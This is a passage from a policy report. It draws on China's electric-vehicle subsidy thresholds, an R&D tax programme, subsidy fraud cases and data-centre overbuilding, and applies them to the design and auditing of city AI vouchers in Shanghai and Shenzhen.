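The comparison with an equal payment is also the best evidence for thresholds. An equal payment for every car cuts the price of a small, cheap car by a larger percentage than that of an expensive one, and gives the maker of the small car no reason to improve it. In the simulation, carmakers fitted smaller batteries under an equal payment, which also favoured models that buyers valued less.

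Minimum requirements also excluded the weakest cars from subsidies, which ICCT says was the purpose. Nearly every model in the 2015–2018 data gained range from one year to the next, some by more than 100 km. The average electric car in those data had a range of 208 km. By 2020, a battery car needed a range of 300 km to qualify for any subsidy.

The thresholds did not cause all of the improvement in range. Battery capacity cost carmakers about 20% less each year, falling from 3,620 yuan per kilowatt-hour in 2015 to 1,874 in 2018, so range would have grown under almost any subsidy. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) lists other measures in force at the same time, including charging stations and local restrictions on petrol cars. The clusters at 150, 300 and 400 km are good evidence that the thresholds affected design, but they don't show how much shorter ranges would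 have been without the thresholds.

One price threshold seems to have helped buyers directly. In 2020 the government stopped subsidizing cars that cost more than 300,000 yuan before the subsidy, except those with swappable batteries. ICCT reports that within days Tesla cut the price of its Chinese-made Model 3 from 355,800 to 291,800 yuan to stay eligible. But the cut was 64,000 yuan, and the maximum subsidy for a private battery car that year was 24,750 yuan, so Tesla probably had other reasons to lower the price, such as selling more cars.

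China also required local content, which did not screen for quality. According to Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), this requirement gave Chinese battery makers an advantage at the expense of consumers and foreign suppliers.

### Paying for denser batteries

From 2017 the subsidy also depended on energy density, which critics say made cars less safe. Chinese electric cars mostly use one of two types of battery. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries tolerate heat and last for many charging cycles, but they are heavy for the energy they hold. Nickel-based, or ternary, batteries hold more energy for their weight and work better in the cold. However, they can catch fire below 200°C, while LFP batteries can withstand more than 500°C, according to The Star's *Could battery fires be the Achilles’ heel of China’s electric vehicle industry?* (2025).

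The test cells in *Thermal Runaway Temperature Prediction of Lithium‐Ion Battery Under Extreme High‐Temperature Shock* give an idea of the difference in energy density. From their listed voltage, capacity and weight, the LFP cell stores about 150 Wh/kg and the nickel-based one about 260. Battery packs hold less energy per kilogram than their cells because they also include a casing, wiring and usually cooling. If these made up 30% of each pack's weight (an invented figure), the packs would store roughly 105 and 180 Wh/kg.

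In 2018 the government multiplied the range-based payment by 0.6 for packs from 105 to 120 Wh/kg, by 1 up to 140, by 1.1 up to 160 and by 1.2 above that. A car with a range of 300 km had a base payment of 45,000 yuan, so it would have earned 27,000 yuan with the LFP pack in this example and 54,000 with the nickel-based pack. The biggest increase came at 120 Wh/kg, where one more watt-hour per kilogram added 18,000 yuan to this car's payment.

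LFP was the more common battery type in the subsidy's early years. *Research on Spent LiFePO4 Electric Vehicle Battery Disposal* reports that LFP had only 32% of the Chinese market by 2019. LFP regained the lead in 2021.

The extra subsidy for a denser battery shrank after 2018. For a car with a range of 300 km, raising the battery from 125 to 160 Wh/kg earned an extra 9,000 yuan in 2018, 3,600 in 2019 and about 1,800 by 2022. By then the density multipliers hardly mattered, because they applied to a much smaller sum. An LFP pack still had to reach 125 Wh/kg to earn any subsidy, which pushed LFP makers to improve, but once they met that minimum they lost very little by not going higher. For most buses, officials replaced the density multiplier in 2019 with one for energy use, though they also raised the minimum density.

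Other factors pushed in the same directions. According to DieselNet, a 2017 industry plan set its own density goals for 2020, of 300 Wh/kg for batteries and 260 Wh/kg for complete battery systems. The steps for range would have favoured dense batteries even without a density rule. *Lithium Iron Phosphate and Layered Transition Metal Oxide Cathode for Power Batteries* notes that rising metal prices later held back nickel-based batteries. The carmaker BYD also introduced the flat LFP "blade" battery, which lets heat escape more easily. The subsidy probably hastened both shifts, but it is unlikely to have caused either alone.

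### Did more cars catch fire?

The public was worried about fires while the density rules were at their strongest. Shen (2019) reported that start-ups such as Nio and Xpeng had faced customer complaints and a series of car fires, and that the government had realised carmakers needed more time to deal with range and battery safety.

*The Analysis of Thermal Safety Development for New Energy Vehicles* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the types of battery involved in Chinese electric-vehicle fires in 2018 and 2019. Nickel-based batteries account for 57% of the fires in one year and 60% in the other, and about a third of the batteries are of unknown type. In the year with 57%, LFP accounts for 10% of all fires and 15% of those with a known battery type, which is about half of its 32% share of the 2019 market. If the rest of the market was nickel-based, a nickel-based battery was between two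 and three times as likely as an LFP battery to be involved in a fire. This estimate is rough because it compares fires among all the vehicles on the road with a single year's market, and the unknown third could change it a good deal.

A later count shows how misleading the raw numbers can be. *Analysis of Domestic New Energy Passenger Vehicle Fire Accidents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists 66 fires that drew wide press coverage between January 2021 and August 2022. Nickel-based batteries were in 42 of the cars and LFP batteries in 24. LFP cars accounted for 8 of the 36 fires in 2021 and 16 of the 30 in 2022. More people were driving cars with LFP batteries by 2022, and 10 of the 16 cars were hybrids, which also carry a petrol engine and its fuel, so the increase surely doesn't mean that LFP batteries became that much more dangerous in a year.

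Chemistry isn't the only cause of fires either. Engineers at the carmaker FAW (He and colleagues) describe a car that burned while parked because an illegal modification had broken the seal on its battery and let rainwater in. In another car, worn wiring near the radiator fan started the fire.

Reported fires more than doubled to 276 in 2021, when the density bonus was worth much less than in 2018. But the number of electric cars was growing quickly, so neither this increase nor the earlier fires show whether the subsidy was responsible. By 2025 Zhu Xichan, a car-safety expert at Tongji University, put the chance of a fire in an electric car below 0.005%, which he considered close to the figure for petrol cars. *新能源汽车起火难题破解进行时* (李嫒嫒, 2025) quotes this estimate and also reports that carmakers recalled 283,000 electric and hybrid cars in 2024 over battery problems that could start a fire.

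For a few years, the density rule probably made the average new car somewhat more likely to catch fire, because it paid carmakers to choose the battery that overheats more easily. The fire counts are too poor to show by how much, and the absolute risk appears to have been small. Even a threefold difference between the two battery types would mean a few fires per 100,000 cars.

The subsidy required cars to meet technical standards, including some for vehicle safety, and from 2017 a carmaker could lose money if officials traced an accident to a defect in design or manufacturing. But a carmaker was sure of the density bonus once its battery passed the test, while it faced the penalty only if a car had an accident and someone proved the cause. A firm choosing a battery would therefore sensibly give more weight to the bonus.

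A compulsory national standard, separate from the subsidy, gave stronger protection. From January 2021, it required that a battery pack not burn or explode for five minutes after one of its cells overheats out of control, which gave passengers time to get out. The standard applied to both types of battery. If it had been in force before 2017, carmakers would still have had a reason to choose nickel batteries, but they would have had to pay for the extra protection those batteries needed.

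### Thresholds that firms measure themselves

A government laboratory measured each car's range, but many subsidies rely on figures that firms report themselves. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies the InnoCom programme, which lets a firm pay 15% income tax if it spends a large enough share of its revenue on research and meets other conditions. The normal rate for Chinese-owned firms was 33% until 2008 and 25% afterwards.

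Until 2008, all firms had to spend 5% of revenue on R&D to qualify. The government then set the threshold at 6% for firms with sales below 50 million yuan, 4% for those with sales up to 200 million, and 3% for larger ones. Tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year show that firms clustered at the threshold for their size and not at the others. Large foreign-owned firms, which had separate tax breaks, began to do so only after the 2008 reform ended those breaks.

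Suppose a company has sales of 300 million yuan and a profit of 30 million, and spends 7 million on real research. If it spent 9 million, it would qualify for a tax rate of 15% instead of 25%, saving it 3 million yuan a year. It could spend another 2 million on research, or it could count as research 2 million that it already spends on managers' pay and travel. Chinese accounts list research as a type of administrative expense, so the second option needs only a change of label.

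Many firms seem to have relabelled other expenses as research. Chen and colleagues found a sudden drop in non-research administrative expenses just above each threshold. Among large firms, the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to report. Some of these firms may really have shifted money from administration to research, or begun to count research they had previously missed. Using a model of how firms choose between real and relabelled spending, Chen and colleagues estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled.

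The rest of the reported research was real. Near the thresholds, reported research in 2011 was about 25% higher among large firms than it would have been without the programme, 17% higher among medium-sized firms and 10% higher among small ones. The model implies that doubling real research raises a firm's productivity by 9%. Firms relabelled spending where nobody outside the firm had a matching record. There was no sign that they misstated their sales, and inventing purchases would have been risky because the tax office also holds the suppliers' invoices.

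If relabelling is rare, a tax credit that rises steadily with research spending works better than a threshold, just as a smooth payment for range did for cars. If relabelling is common, the finding for cars can reverse, and a threshold can produce more real research for the money. A demanding threshold leaves inspectors with fewer firms to examine than a credit open to everyone, so they can look at each one more closely. Every InnoCom applicant undergoes a special audit.

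The threshold has to stay high for this to work. In simulations, a lower threshold or a larger tax cut attracted less productive firms with more to gain from relabelling. But a demanding process can also leave out suitable firms, and between 50% and 64% of the large firms that could have qualified never did. By the paper's estimates, the programme breaks even for the country as a whole if doubling average research raises other firms' productivity by 6.9%. Studies elsewhere often find larger effects.

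### Drawing the line for AI

These results come from cars and tax returns, so applying them to AI is inference. AI products differ from both, partly because a supplier can change software overnight. Still, for each measure a city might choose, it is useful to ask what the cheapest way to pass the threshold would be and who would notice if a supplier took it.

The number of agents deployed looks like the weakest choice. A city that paid firms for reaching a quota would have to decide what counts as one agent. A supplier could split a single agent that handles orders into one that reads them, one that checks stock and one that writes the reply. It could also rename an ordinary program the factory has used for years, much as firms renamed their travel costs. Only the firm knows how the work was divided before.

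Model size, usually counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is easier to verify but is a poor measure of usefulness. Battery capacity worked well as a basis for the car subsidy because a larger battery almost always means more range. But a developer can add parameters that do very little, and the user then pays to run a larger model for the same answers. A minimum size would also exclude small models that do a narrow job well.

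Token counts are much easier to abuse when they trigger a fixed payment instead of a percentage refund. Suppose a city pays 50,000 yuan to any firm that uses 100 million tokens in a year, and a million tokens cost 5 yuan. A firm that has used 60 million by December can buy the other 40 million for 200 yuan, generate text it doesn't need, and qualify for the payment with an accurate log from its supplier.

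A benchmark score is closer to a measured range, as long as someone other than the developer runs the test and keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train on them. Luck still affects the score, much more than it affects a range test. A model that gets 78% of such questions right on average has about a 15% chance of scoring 80% or more on a set of 500. If its developer can try five times with fresh questions, the chance of reaching 80% at least once rises to about 56%. The city should therefore limit the number of attempts or average the scores.

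Luck matters less when the payment rises smoothly, because two extra points bring only a little extra money. For test scores measured by an outside laboratory, the car results support a minimum score that excludes bad products and a payment that rises steadily above it. For anything that firms report themselves, the research results support a single demanding threshold, few applicants and a proper audit of each. Stepped payments with light checking are easy to write into a rulebook, but there is little reason to use them in either case.

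Developers could also raise a score by making a system riskier, as carmakers did with denser batteries. An agent that can open every file in a company will probably finish more test tasks than one that has to ask permission, but it can also leak more. The car subsidy's 2019 formula offers a partial answer. It started from the smaller of two amounts, the payment for range or 550 yuan per kilowatt-hour of battery. A car that reached 250 km with a 25-kilowatt-hour battery therefore started from 13,750 yuan instead of 18,000, which removed some of the reward for shrinking the car. A city could likewise base its payment on the lower of two scores, one for completing tasks and one for resisting attacks, so that a developer couldn't offset poor security with greater usefulness.

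The threshold also has to rise over time. China raised the minimum range from 80 km in 2013 to 300 km in 2020, usually giving carmakers several quarters' notice. In 2020, cars that met only the previous year's rules could still receive half the old payment for three months. AI models improve faster than cars, so a score that few products can reach when officials draft the rule may exclude almost nothing by the time they pay the first claim. Officials could instead set the threshold relative to the products then on sale, for example by excluding the bottom quarter in each round of testing. That would make it harder for suppliers to aim for the exact pass mark, but also harder for them to plan.

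## Checking that the claimed use was real

An eligibility threshold tests only the product, so the government also has to find out whether anyone bought and used it. China's electric-vehicle subsidy was easy to cheat because manufacturers sold at a discount and then claimed the money back themselves, which meant they could invent a sale without a buyer's cooperation.

### Buses that nobody built

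In January 2016 the finance ministry and three other central bodies began investigating false claims, according to CGTN's *Seven Chinese automakers punished for electric-vehicle subsidy fraud* (2017). IndustryWeek's *Phantom Sales, Faked Papers Found in China Auto Subsidy Probe* (2016) reports that the investigation covered 90 manufacturers and 401,000 vehicles. That September the ministry named five bus makers that had illegally obtained 1.01 billion yuan in 2015 and claimed to have sold 3,547 vehicles that were unfinished or unsold, according to Li's *Five NEV swindlers exposed, punished* (2016). That averages about 285,000 yuan a vehicle.

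The worst offender was Gemsea, a company in Suzhou, which collected 261.6 million yuan for 1,131 vehicles. *China's electric vehicle industry shaken by scandal* (Mcdonald, 2016) reports that the company made no electric buses. Fortune's *China Punishes 5 Auto Firms for Green Car Subsidy Violations* (2016) reports that the company forged manufacturing and sales certificates as well as vehicle licences. The other four firms had claimed for vehicles they hadn't finished building. One of them, King Long's Suzhou company, took the largest sum, 520 million yuan.

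The ministry ordered all five to return the money and barred them from receiving subsidies starting in 2016. It revoked Gemsea's production licence and fined the other four half of what they had wrongly received. Caixin's *Electric-Car Maker Officials Investigated, Charged* (2016) reports that police had by then arrested the person who controlled Gemsea, two other executives and a Suzhou traffic police officer on suspicion of fraud. Traffic police register vehicles in China, so the officer's arrest raises the possibility that the registration records meant to expose false sales were also false.

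John Zeng, a car-industry consultant whom Mcdonald quotes, thinks the fraud centred on buses because a bus could earn up to 500,000 yuan in subsidies, ten times the maximum for a car. He also says officials could follow car sales more closely because drivers register their vehicles.

Some makers built and sold real vehicles but fitted smaller batteries than they had declared. The industry ministry punished seven companies for this in February 2017, removing them from the list of eligible makers and giving them two months to correct the problem. One was the carmaker Lifan, which had 2,395 ineligible cars and about 114 million yuan of central subsidy at stake, according to Fortune China's *中国处罚电动汽车制造商* (2016). A laboratory range test would not catch this, since the maker can send the laboratory a car with the declared battery and fit a cheaper one in the cars it sells. AI suppliers could do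 the same more easily, by passing a test with a large model and answering customers with a smaller one.

Nobody knows how much the government lost in total. The five bus makers' 1.01 billion yuan was about 3% of what the central government had spent by the end of 2015. Caixin's *Beijing Recovers 2.3 Billion Yuan Amid Crackdown on Green-Car Subsidy Fraud* (2017) estimates the total fraud at 10 billion, which would be 30% of that spending, although the estimate may include local subsidies. The finance minister, quoted in SHINE's *Green energy car firms punished for fraud*, said recovered subsidies and fines came to about 2.3 billion. If both figures are right, the cheating firms gave back less than a quarter of what they took.

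The fraud also hurt honest firms, because the government stopped paying subsidies to electric-vehicle makers while it investigated. IndustryWeek notes that at least one maker, Anhui Jianghuai, would have been unprofitable without the subsidies.

### A minimum distance

Investigators also found vehicles that had stood idle since the maker received its payment. Checking sales certificates would not have exposed these, because the vehicles existed. After the scandal, according to DieselNet, officials therefore required owners of commercial vehicles to show that each one had been driven a minimum distance, apparently 30,000 km, before the subsidy was paid. Under a later version of the rule, described on the *CHINA EV SALES* page of the car-sales website wattev2buy, the government would take the subsidy back if a vehicle did not cover 20,000 km within two years.

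The second version, about 27 km a day, is much easier to meet. China's transport ministry, 交通运输部, set a stricter test for a separate subsidy towards the running costs of electric city buses. Each bus had to cover 30,000 km every year, or about 82 km a day.

A distance rule stops a firm like Gemsea from claiming subsidies for buses that don't exist. It is weaker against a firm with a real bus that nobody wants. If driving the bus empty costs 3 yuan a kilometre (an invented figure), 30,000 km costs 90,000 yuan, much less than the average subsidy the five bus makers collected. But the firm would also have to build the bus, which would take away most of the profit unless it could build the bus very cheaply or sell it afterwards.

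### Missing receipts and missing kilometres

A much later audit shows why a rejected claim is not necessarily fraudulent. In June 2025 the industry ministry published a first review of 75,814 vehicles from 2016 to 2020 for which makers were still claiming subsidies. It rejected 21,725 of them, or 28.7%, and cut the total payment by 864.9 million yuan. The Standard reported that Chery and BYD accounted for nearly 60% of the improper claims, which is their share of the rejected vehicles. *国内车企新能源补贴清算现8.6亿元差额* (熊 and 龚, 2025) calculated that their share of the money was 44%.

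Chery had 7,663 vehicles rejected. CarSifu's *Chery denies improper subsidy claims on eco-friendly cars* (2025) breaks this down into 7,643 without the required certificates and 19 that had not covered the required distance. Chery said the audit newly required receipts from the final sale, which the rules had not required dealers to collect when it sold the cars. It also said it had told the authorities about the missing receipts beforehand and they had advised it to submit the claims anyway. The ministry did not accuse Chery of fraud.

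The reasons were more varied at BYD, which gave no public explanation. 熊 and 龚 list missing paperwork, 168 vehicles whose batteries did not match the declared figures, and vehicles that had not uploaded their running data (396 for 2017, 525 for 2018 and 32 for 2020). BYD also claimed for 603 cars of one model for 2019, and the ministry rejected 512 of them because they had not been driven far enough. Those cars could have been sitting in a dealer's yard, or their owners could have seldom driven them.

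The results also depended on who reviewed the claims. Tesla's claim of about 11.2 million yuan for 538 vehicles passed the first review in full. Huang reports in *A Single Carmaker Took a Third of China’s USD203 Million* that Tesla had lost 7.6 million yuan of that by the final review in August. The cut for BAIC BJEV, a Beijing carmaker, rose from 54 million yuan to 163 million. When two reviews of the same claims differ this much, a single rejection rate is weak evidence of how much cheating there was.

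The 28.7% figure also doesn't describe the subsidy as a whole, because the 2025 audit dealt with leftover claims, which probably included more than their share of difficult ones. An earlier settlement for the same years covered 1,097,400 vehicles and 32.9 billion yuan, according to 42HOW's *Is the subsidy of tens of billions of dollars for new energy* (2021).

These cases need different checks, and each has a likely counterpart in AI:

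| What was wrong | Vehicle case | What would reveal it | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| No product | Gemsea's buses | A visit to the supposed buyer | A contract for a model that nobody runs |
| Unfinished product | The other four bus makers | Inspection on delivery | A system signed off before it works |
| Weaker product than declared | Lifan's batteries | Tests on units already sold | A smaller model than the contract names |
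| Too little use | 512 BYD cars | Distance records | An assistant that staff never open |
| Missing proof | 7,643 Chery vehicles | Other records of the sale and of use | Logs deleted before the audit |

Only some of the rows involve lying, so a city that treated them all alike would either punish careless record-keepers for fraud or excuse the next fraud like Gemsea's as a paperwork problem. A city can avoid most cases of missing proof by telling firms on the first day exactly which records to keep and for how long.

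Newer schemes have to deal with a harder case, in which the car and its registration are genuine but nobody is using the car. Chinese manufacturers under pressure to meet sales targets sometimes pass new cars in bulk to dealers, who register them and then sell them as "zero-mileage used cars". TopAuto's *R2.15 billion problem for Chinese car brands* reports that some places paused their consumer subsidies to find out whether dealers had used such cars to claim rebates.

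### What Shanghai asks applicants to prove

Shanghai's vouchers have an advantage over the early car subsidy because a sham claim usually needs two companies to cooperate. The user of the computing or model normally pays the supplier first and then makes the claim. The city's economic commission, 上海市经济信息化委, lists what else it asks for in the forms for its 2026 vouchers.

The supplier must be unrelated to the applicant. China had already had trouble with related companies in 2015, when officials cut BYD's car subsidies over idle vehicles held by its own affiliates. The audit template includes the applicant's three largest shareholders, which should reveal a parent company that sells computing to its subsidiary. It wouldn't reveal an unrelated supplier and applicant who have agreed to split a refund, or a supplier owned by the manager's cousin.

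The applicant then supplies contracts or orders, the supplier's bills, bank payment slips and a report from an outside auditor. The auditor reviews the accounts, contracts and bank records and gives an opinion only on whether the table of spending is correct and true. The report is addressed to the applicant, which suggests that the applicant hires the auditor. If so, the auditor has some reason not to upset its client, although a false opinion would put its licence at risk.

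For computing, Shanghai also asks for a record of every task, with start and end times to the second. The form includes a filled-in sample for a firm that rented 128 cards (AI processors) for 90 days, or 11,520 card-days.

| Task in the sample | Cards | Running time in 2025 | Card-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOE-Step-1 | 72 | 1 January to 20 February | 3,663.00 |
| MOE-Step-2 | 72 | 21 February to 15 March | 1,581.00 |
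| llamapro-1 | 56 | 5 January to 1 February | 1,523.28 |
| llamapro-2 | 56 | 8 February to 12 March | 1,809.22 |
| MOE-Step-3 | 128 | 18 to 31 March | 1,613.55 |
| Total | | | 10,190.05 |

The firm in the sample therefore used 88.46% of what it rented. An inspector can check such a table without knowing anything about AI. The overlapping tasks use 72 and 56 cards, for a total of exactly the 128 rented, so a table showing 140 cards in use on the same day would have to be wrong. Applicants must bring the electronic logs and a search tool to the review, where officials can pick any row and ask to see the matching log entry.

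The commission uses the table to verify and calculate the subsidy, but the form sets no minimum rate of use. The commission also relies on logs that the applicant provides. The file names in the sample look like the output of Slurm, a common program for scheduling jobs on large computers, and such files are usually plain text that their owner can edit. A copy sent directly by the supplier would be harder for the applicant to alter, unless the supplier took part in the fraud.

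The evidence of use is weaker for models than for computing. For a model that the buyer calls over the internet, the applicant gives the number of tokens and the supplier's bill. For a private copy, the audit file needs only a certificate that the buyer has accepted it. The buyer promises to keep using the model and to cooperate with later checks, but the file contains no count of how often anyone has used it. A firm could therefore have a complete file even if it never used the model after signing the certificate.

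Honest paperwork can show how much a firm spent and, for computing, how long the processors ran. The evidence that the system worked well is the firm's own description. One example on the form describes a text-to-image model that now draws hands correctly more often, but the form does not require error rates from before and after. The applicant also only has to promise that its use of the model or data is lawful and won't endanger the public or infringe anyone's rights.

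A short review can't fill these gaps. Shanghai's first claim window in 2026 closed on 27 May, and the city's district offices then had a week to check that the documents were genuine and complete.

### How a genuine log can support a false claim

Running time is harder to fake than a sales certificate, but a supplier with idle processors can produce it cheaply. Suppose the 128 cards in Shanghai's sample rent for 100 yuan a day each (an invented price). A 90-day contract comes to 1,152,000 yuan, and a 30% refund is worth 345,600 yuan. The customer pays in full and the supplier secretly returns the money, as with the worthless system C earlier. To produce a log, the supplier trains a model that nobody wants on the cards. If electricity and cooling cost 10 yuan per card-day, the training costs 115,200 yuan, which leaves the two firms 230,400 yuan of the refund to share before tax.

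The contract, bank slips and log in this case are all genuine. The false part is the secret repayment, which might go through a third company and never appear in the accounts the auditor sees.

An official trying to detect faked use would need evidence beyond the claim itself. The supplier's bank records might show money flowing back to the customer. The customer's staff should be able to say what the trained model is for and show it working. Real use also leaves irregular traces that faked use may lack. A customer-service model gets more questions on a Monday morning than at four on a Sunday morning, and a training run usually leaves behind failed attempts and saved versions. A careful cheat could imitate all this, but doing so would cost more.

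A platform that handles each model call as it happens, like the one in Beijing E-Town, could give the city its own record of use, so it would not have to rely on logs that the applicant might have edited. This would not stop suppliers from secretly paying for pointless calls.

### Shenzhen's checks

Shenzhen requires less written proof of use but gives its officials more ways to investigate. The city's industry bureau, 深圳市工业和信息化局, issued revised procedures, *打造人工智能先锋城市项目扶持计划操作规程* (2026), that took effect on 1 May. A firm signs up with an unrelated, bureau-approved supplier and applies for a model voucher. After using the service, it submits invoices, proof of payment and a report on the finished project to claim up to 30% of the cost, normally to a limit of 1 million yuan a year.

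The bureau can then order an audit or a site visit if it sees a need. It picks the auditor from firms that have won a government tender, so the auditor doesn't depend on the applicant for its next job. At least two officials must make each site visit and keep a record of it, which makes bribery harder. Before paying, the bureau asks other city departments whether the firm has claimed twice for the same thing and whether its figures match those it gave the statistics office. It also publishes the firm's name, project and proposed payment for five working days. During that time anyone can object, including rivals and former employees, who may well know things that an auditor wouldn't find in the accounts. The bureau must look into every objection.

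Shenzhen also removed two checks in 2026. Its bureau no longer sends model voucher applications to a panel of experts. It has also dropped a rule that a firm seeking a grant for developing and selling an AI product must have signed at least five contracts or gained 100,000 individual users, with higher thresholds for the largest grants. The bureau wanted to make the scheme easier for small companies. The contracts were evidence from outside the applicant, though a firm can fake five of them. The experts who still judge these grants will now have to ask for similar evidence case by case.

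Shenzhen refunds part of a firm's spending on model services only if the firm spends at least 500,000 yuan, which gives honest firms a reason to buy services they don't need. A company that needs only 400,000 yuan's worth gets no refund. If it buys another 100,000 yuan's worth, it can claim 150,000 and end up 50,000 better off. Any company that needs between 350,000 and 500,000 yuan's worth can gain this way. The claim involves no false statement, so an auditor or site inspector would find no grounds to refuse it.

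Until 2026 the minimum was 1 million yuan, so the new rule at least halves the reward for reaching it. Paying only for spending above a certain level would remove the jump in payment at the minimum altogether, while still sparing officials from checking thousands of tiny claims.

### When a false claim pays

Stricter checks cost money and annoy honest applicants, so a city needs some idea of how much checking is enough. Suppose a false claim earns 50,000 yuan and costs 5,000 to prepare, and the city catches a share *p* of such claims. If a firm that gets caught only has to repay, its average profit is

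50,000 × (1 − *p*) − 5,000

If the only penalty is repayment, a firm caught making a false claim loses just the 5,000 yuan it spent on papers. The expected gain from cheating is therefore above zero unless the city catches more than 90% of false claims, which no inspectorate is likely to manage.

A fine changes the result. If it equals *f* times the subsidy, fraud stops paying once *p* exceeds 0.9 ÷ (1 + *f*).

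| Fine on top of repayment | Share of false claims the city must catch |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Half the subsidy, as in 2016 | 60% |
| Equal to the subsidy | 45% |
| Twice the subsidy | 30% |
| Eight times the subsidy | 10% |

Repayment is the only financial penalty listed in Shanghai's forms. Applicants also accept legal responsibility for the truth of their documents, so proven fraud could bring further penalties. Under Shenzhen's procedures, the city will recover the whole subsidy with interest and refer suspected crimes to the judicial authorities, including crimes by its own officials and by auditors who help an applicant cheat.

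The interest matters because reviews can come years later. In 2025, China's industry ministry reviewed its leftover car claims from 2016 to 2020. A firm that held 50,000 yuan for five years at 3% would earn about 8,000 yuan, more than the 5,000 it had spent on the false claim. If it had to return only the original sum, it would still profit from the fraud even though the city caught it.

By this measure, cheating on the car subsidy seems to have been very profitable before 2016. Repayments and fines deter cheating only if firms expect to lose at least 0.90 yuan for each yuan they take, and the official and estimated totals imply a loss of about 0.23 yuan. That figure leaves out Gemsea's loss of its licence, the arrests and the loss of future subsidies. An established company with a brand and years of subsidy claims ahead of it would fear those more than a fine. A company set up only to collect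 vouchers has little to lose, and may have no money left by the time officials try to recover the subsidy.

For that kind of applicant, it is better to check first and pay afterwards. The car subsidy paid some money after checking and some in advance. Chery said its rejected claims covered money it had never received, so it had nothing to give back. Where the government had paid in advance, it had to ask for the money back. Chongqing's finance bureau told two vehicle makers in November 2023 to return their overpayments by 20 January (重庆市财政局, 2023). This works with large manufacturers because they will still be in business at the deadline.

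When a city pays late, small firms have to do without the money while they wait. The city could pay small claims quickly and hold back part of each large one until someone has visited. It could also choose some claims for inspection at random and keep the choice secret, so that no applicant can be sure of avoiding inspection. If inspections catch four out of five sham claims, a fine equal to the subsidy deters fraud only when officials inspect at least 56% of claims (0.45 ÷ 0.8). With a fine of eight times the subsidy, inspecting 12.5% would be enough.

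Heavy fines reduce the need for inspections, but they are dangerous when inspectors make mistakes. Had the ministry applied the eightfold fine to every rejected vehicle in 2025, Chery would have owed nearly 2 billion yuan, almost all of it for missing receipts that Chery says nobody had asked it to keep. Many small firms would sensibly avoid a voucher that carried this risk. A firm that cannot prove its claim should lose only the subsidy. Officials should fine a firm only when they can show that its statement was false and that the firm knew it.

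## Deciding who hands out the money: rival cities, favoured firms and excess capacity

A subsidy can waste money even when every claim is honest, because dozens of cities may pay for the same thing. Chinese cities compete to host AI companies, which bring jobs, tax revenue and achievements that local leaders can cite when they come up for promotion. If the country ends up with more computing centres than it can use, the cities that built them bear only part of the loss.

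Suppose two neighbouring cities each consider building a centre that costs 100 million yuan. There is enough demand for one centre. Meeting that demand brings in 120 million, which the cities split equally if both build. Each city pays 30 million towards its own centre, and state-owned companies, banks and the central government pay the other 70 million.

| | Gain to each city that builds | Cost to the other payers | Result for the country |
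|---|---|---|---|
| One city builds | 90 million | 70 million | Gain of 20 million |
| Both cities build | 30 million | 140 million | Loss of 80 million |

Each city gains by building, whatever its neighbour does. So both build, and the country spends 200 million yuan to meet demand worth 120 million. If each city had to pay more than 60 million itself, a second centre would lose money for its city, and officials would have a reason to leave the market to their neighbours.

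Local governments do find ways to pass costs on. Trivium China's *Cooking the books* (2026), a summary of that year's national audit, reports that 17 counties overstated the revenue they expected from projects worth 12.2 billion yuan. This let them borrow through a type of bond reserved for projects that can repay the debt from their own income. When the income fell short, the counties had to repay from taxes or new borrowing. Trivium doesn't say whether any of these projects were computing centres, but an official who wants a centre has the same incentive to overstate its revenue. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that local officials change posts every three to five years, so a successor may well have to deal with the debt.

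Wang's examples show that when Beijing signals its priorities and the provinces respond, cities, investors and founders are also drawn into the same industries. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, about 40% of the world's total. After the industry ministry published guidelines on humanoid robots in November 2023, more than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years. Districts have also rushed to fund OpenClaw, an AI agent.

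### Building ahead of the customers

Computing centres are the clearest case of overbuilding in AI. In 2021 the NDRC announced "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan to serve customers in the east from data centres in western regions, where electricity is cheap. The release of ChatGPT then set off a rush for AI chips and data centres to house them. At the height of the rush, from late 2023 to early 2024, companies and local governments announced more than 500 data-centre projects, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. Builders had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, according to an MIT Technology Review investigation cited in TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*.

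According to procurement documents reviewed in a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025), state investment in these centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Another 12.4 billion followed by July 2025, most of it in the far-western region of Xinjiang. By then local governments were having doubts, and they and their partners had cancelled more than 100 projects in the 18 months before the report, compared with 11 in 2023.

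Four people told Reuters that the centres were using about 20% to 30% of their capacity. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) reports that up to 80% of new computing resources stood idle, a similar figure that MIT Technology Review took from Chinese news outlets. These are estimates by unnamed insiders and second-hand reports, not measurements. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, call the assumption that China's data centres are empty "lazy", and note that published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. They have mapped more than 1,000 facilities building by building, though they also sell the data.

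Some empty space is normal in a fast-growing industry. Sean (2026), in *GDS Q3 2026*, reports that the data-centre company GDS takes about 12 months to fill a new hall. If an industry doubled its capacity at a steady pace over a year, and each new hall filled evenly over 12 months, about a quarter of the total would be empty at the end of that year. Growth alone therefore doesn't explain a vacancy of 70% or 80%. The central government's actions also suggest the problem was real. The NDRC set a target of getting at least 60% of the country's data centres into use, and officials began planning a state-run cloud service to sell the surplus.

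Many of the idle centres were in the wrong place. The western plan called for data to reach users within 20 milliseconds by 2025, but a project manager at a server company told Reuters that many remote centres missed that target. The manager said investors and local governments had built without considering real demand because they expected government offices and state-owned firms to be the customers. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, said that putting data centres in remote western provinces made no economic sense in the first place.

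Centres also held a mixture of Nvidia chips and Chinese ones, such as Huawei's Ascend. Developers often need to rework software written for one family of chips before it will run on another, so a firm short of Nvidia processors can't simply move its work to idle Ascends. Demand had also shifted away from large-scale training. Of the 144 companies that registered in 2024 to develop large language models, only about 10% were still investing in it a year or so later, according to Sixth Tone. Most of the others had started adapting existing models, typically DeepSeek's, which takes much less computing.

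### Beijing's limits and the ways round them

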